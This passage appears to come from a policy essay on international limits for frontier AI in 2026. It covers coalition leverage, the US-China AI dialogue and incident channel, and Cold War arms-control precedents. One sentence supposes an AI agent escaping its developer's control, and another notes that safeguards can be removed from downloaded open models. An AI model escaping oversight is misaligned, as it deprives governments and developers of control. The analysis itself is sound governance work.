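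A rule about training is harder to confine to one market than a rule about features. A company can switch off a feature for European users and leave it on elsewhere, but developers usually train one model for the whole world. Companies can also keep a product out of a market, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld a new model from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. If enough companies did that, voters in the coalition's countries might turn against the rule before the companies accepted it.

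The coalition also has some influence over the supply of chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Netherlands signed both the September appeal and the Paris Call. This influence would be hard to use against the United States, because ASML's machines contain American parts and the American government already influences where they go. The American government could also retaliate. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies.

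Coalitions can also set norms. The landmine ban did so for years, even among major powers outside it. A norm against letting AI choose human targets might make some armies more careful. But market access and norms both work badly against secret or military AI. An army does not need to sell its drones in Europe, and a laboratory that uses a model only to build the next one is not selling anything the coalition could exclude from its market.

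These limits are a strong objection to relying on a coalition for a red line on frontier AI. A coalition could regulate what its citizens buy, but the United States and China would remain legally free to develop whatever they liked. The case for a coalition is better if its members use it to agree on tests, definitions and ways to report incidents, so that a text is ready if the two countries change their minds.

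### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The two governments held their first AI dialogue in September, during trade talks in the United States, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi Jinping then visited Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government published its own account of what he and Trump had agreed.

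In the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the United States announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The two governments agreed to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and to set up a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The next exchange was due by November according to the American statement, and in November according to the Chinese one. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describes the same two measures.

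This arrangement prohibits nothing, so either country could train any system and use it for any purpose, and would only have to talk about it. There is also little sign that it creates legal duties. States can make a binding agreement without calling it a treaty, but they have to intend to bind themselves, and neither government's statement shows that intention. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) concludes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

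A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union shows what a firmer version could look like. It required each country to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. It banned no weapons either, but it was binding and described the kind of event each side had to report.

It is unclear what would trigger an alert under the AI arrangement. Bessent wanted each government to be able to warn the other quickly if one of its models was involved in a serious incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that the two governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Without a definition of "serious", a government that kept quiet about an escaped agent could plausibly say that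 it had not broken its commitment. The government might also not know of the escape if the company had not reported it.

Bessent described a slightly wider purpose on 10 November, shortly before Trump and Xi were due to meet again at a summit in Shenzhen. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in control. He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

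Including the dialogue in the trade talks could help it, because negotiators can exchange concessions and China cares a great deal about access to chips. But a quarrel over tariffs might also interrupt the AI talks. At the September summit, the leaders extended their trade truce by only two months, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026). The two countries also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, which might be a better place for limits on military AI.

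Even a loosely defined channel could be useful. In the race model, rivals may both race if they disagree about how large the shared harm is, and honest accounts of real incidents could bring their estimates closer together. This would depend on whether each side believed the other's warnings, since either government might suspect the other of exaggerating a danger to slow its rival down.

### Whether two states would be enough

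A limit agreed between the United States and China could cover most frontier AI, since nearly all the leading developers are in those two countries. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, so a suitably drafted American law could apply to it. Negotiations would also be simpler, because only two governments would have to agree on a text and inspect each other. A two-country agreement would also suit an American administration that dislikes international bodies but is willing to deal directly with a rival.

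Critics could object that a US-China agreement let two governments decide a question that affects everyone. At Bridgetown, Mia Mottley said that all countries should be able to develop, test and use AI in the way they choose. A promise by Washington and Beijing not to let AI launch their nuclear weapons would hardly conflict with that, since it would restrict only themselves and make others safer. A shared cap on frontier AI would conflict with it more if the two countries then used their control of chips and models to keep everyone else below the cap. Without such pressure, though, other countries might exceed it.

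That could happen sooner than it seems. Suppose the two states forbid training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and a developer elsewhere can afford only 10<sup>24</sup>. If training efficiency rises tenfold every three and a half years, as Patel and Han's experiments suggest, that developer could match the capability of a run at the limit in about seven years. American and Chinese companies might evade the limit even sooner by training in a third country, unless the treaty also covered their foreign subsidiaries and the data centres they rent abroad.

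Openly released models create a different gap. The best ones are Chinese, so a deal that included China could restrain the most important source of new releases, which a coalition of Western states could not. But someone in a country outside the deal could still remove the safeguards from a model they had already downloaded, or train it further, and that country would have no duty to stop them.

An agreement between the United States and China is therefore enough for a temporary limit on the most expensive systems and for promises about their own armed forces. But a lasting ban on dangerous models would eventually need the agreement of every country where someone could build or adapt one.

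### Starting with a narrow deal and opening it to others

Superpowers have followed a bilateral agreement with a wider one before. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline between their capitals. In August they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They opened it to all states within days, and more than 100 states had signed by the end of the year. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections.

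Talks on a test ban had begun in 1958, before the hotline existed, so the hotline did not produce the treaty. The 2026 incident channel is likewise no sign that a prohibition will follow. The treaty also failed to stop France and China, which had not joined it, from testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. But the test ban shows that great powers can quickly agree on a narrow rule among themselves, leave out what they cannot verify, and then open the agreement to all states.

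The United States and the Soviet Union used a similar method for two of the treaties in the previous section. They presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967 and of the Biological Weapons Convention in 1971, and other states then negotiated over the text. Countries without nuclear weapons won a promise of disarmament talks in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the original drafts had not required. The nuclear powers kept that promise badly, so a similar offer on AI would need something more concrete, such as the regional computing pools proposed at Bridgetown.

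The easiest AI rule to start with may be a single sentence requiring a human to make every decision to use nuclear weapons. China and the United States affirmed that principle in 2024. They could turn it into a binding agreement, ask the other seven nuclear-armed states to join, and have the General Assembly endorse the result. A ban on releasing AI that helps people make biological weapons could instead go through the Security Council. If the five permanent members agreed, the Council could require every state to impose the ban on private developers, as it did for the weapons themselves in 2004.

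This order has advantages for both leading powers. The United States would help write the rule and would not have to accept a new regulator. China would get the UN endorsement it says it wants. The coalition could supply tested evaluation methods and pay for poorer countries' access. However, a finished text from the United States and China would annoy governments that want to help write the rules, so the two countries would have to leave some of it open to change.

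Duties to report incidents might come sooner than a prohibition, because all three efforts already include them. The Norwegian-Finnish appeal and the Paris Call ask for shared reporting, the United States and China plan a channel for it, and Guterres wants countries to learn from one another's near misses. Five months after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, governments adopted a binding treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents, which entered into force a month later. A similar treaty on AI would require states to agree on which events are serious, though it would not be a red line.

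Someone would have to bring the efforts together, and Britain wants to take international AI norms to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). The G20's members include the United States, China, Russia, India and several countries that signed the appeals of 2026. Because the G20 works by consensus and cannot make binding rules, it could start a negotiation but not complete one.

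### The results against the campaign's deadline

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked for an operational agreement with robust enforcement by the end of 2026. By early December of that year, none of the efforts had produced an agreed prohibition or a way to enforce one.

They also fell short of the organisers' more modest plan for the General Assembly to invite negotiations on red lines or for willing governments to announce talks on a treaty. The Russian draft awaiting a vote in the Assembly does not open such talks. The September appeal comes closest to the joint statement the organisers wanted, since leaders from 20 countries asked the UN to explore an institution with a role in verification, but they did not ask it to negotiate a ban.

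Trump and Xi were due to meet once more before the deadline, at the G20 summit in Florida in mid-December. They could have used that meeting to turn the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons into a binding promise, but neither government had announced any plan to do so.
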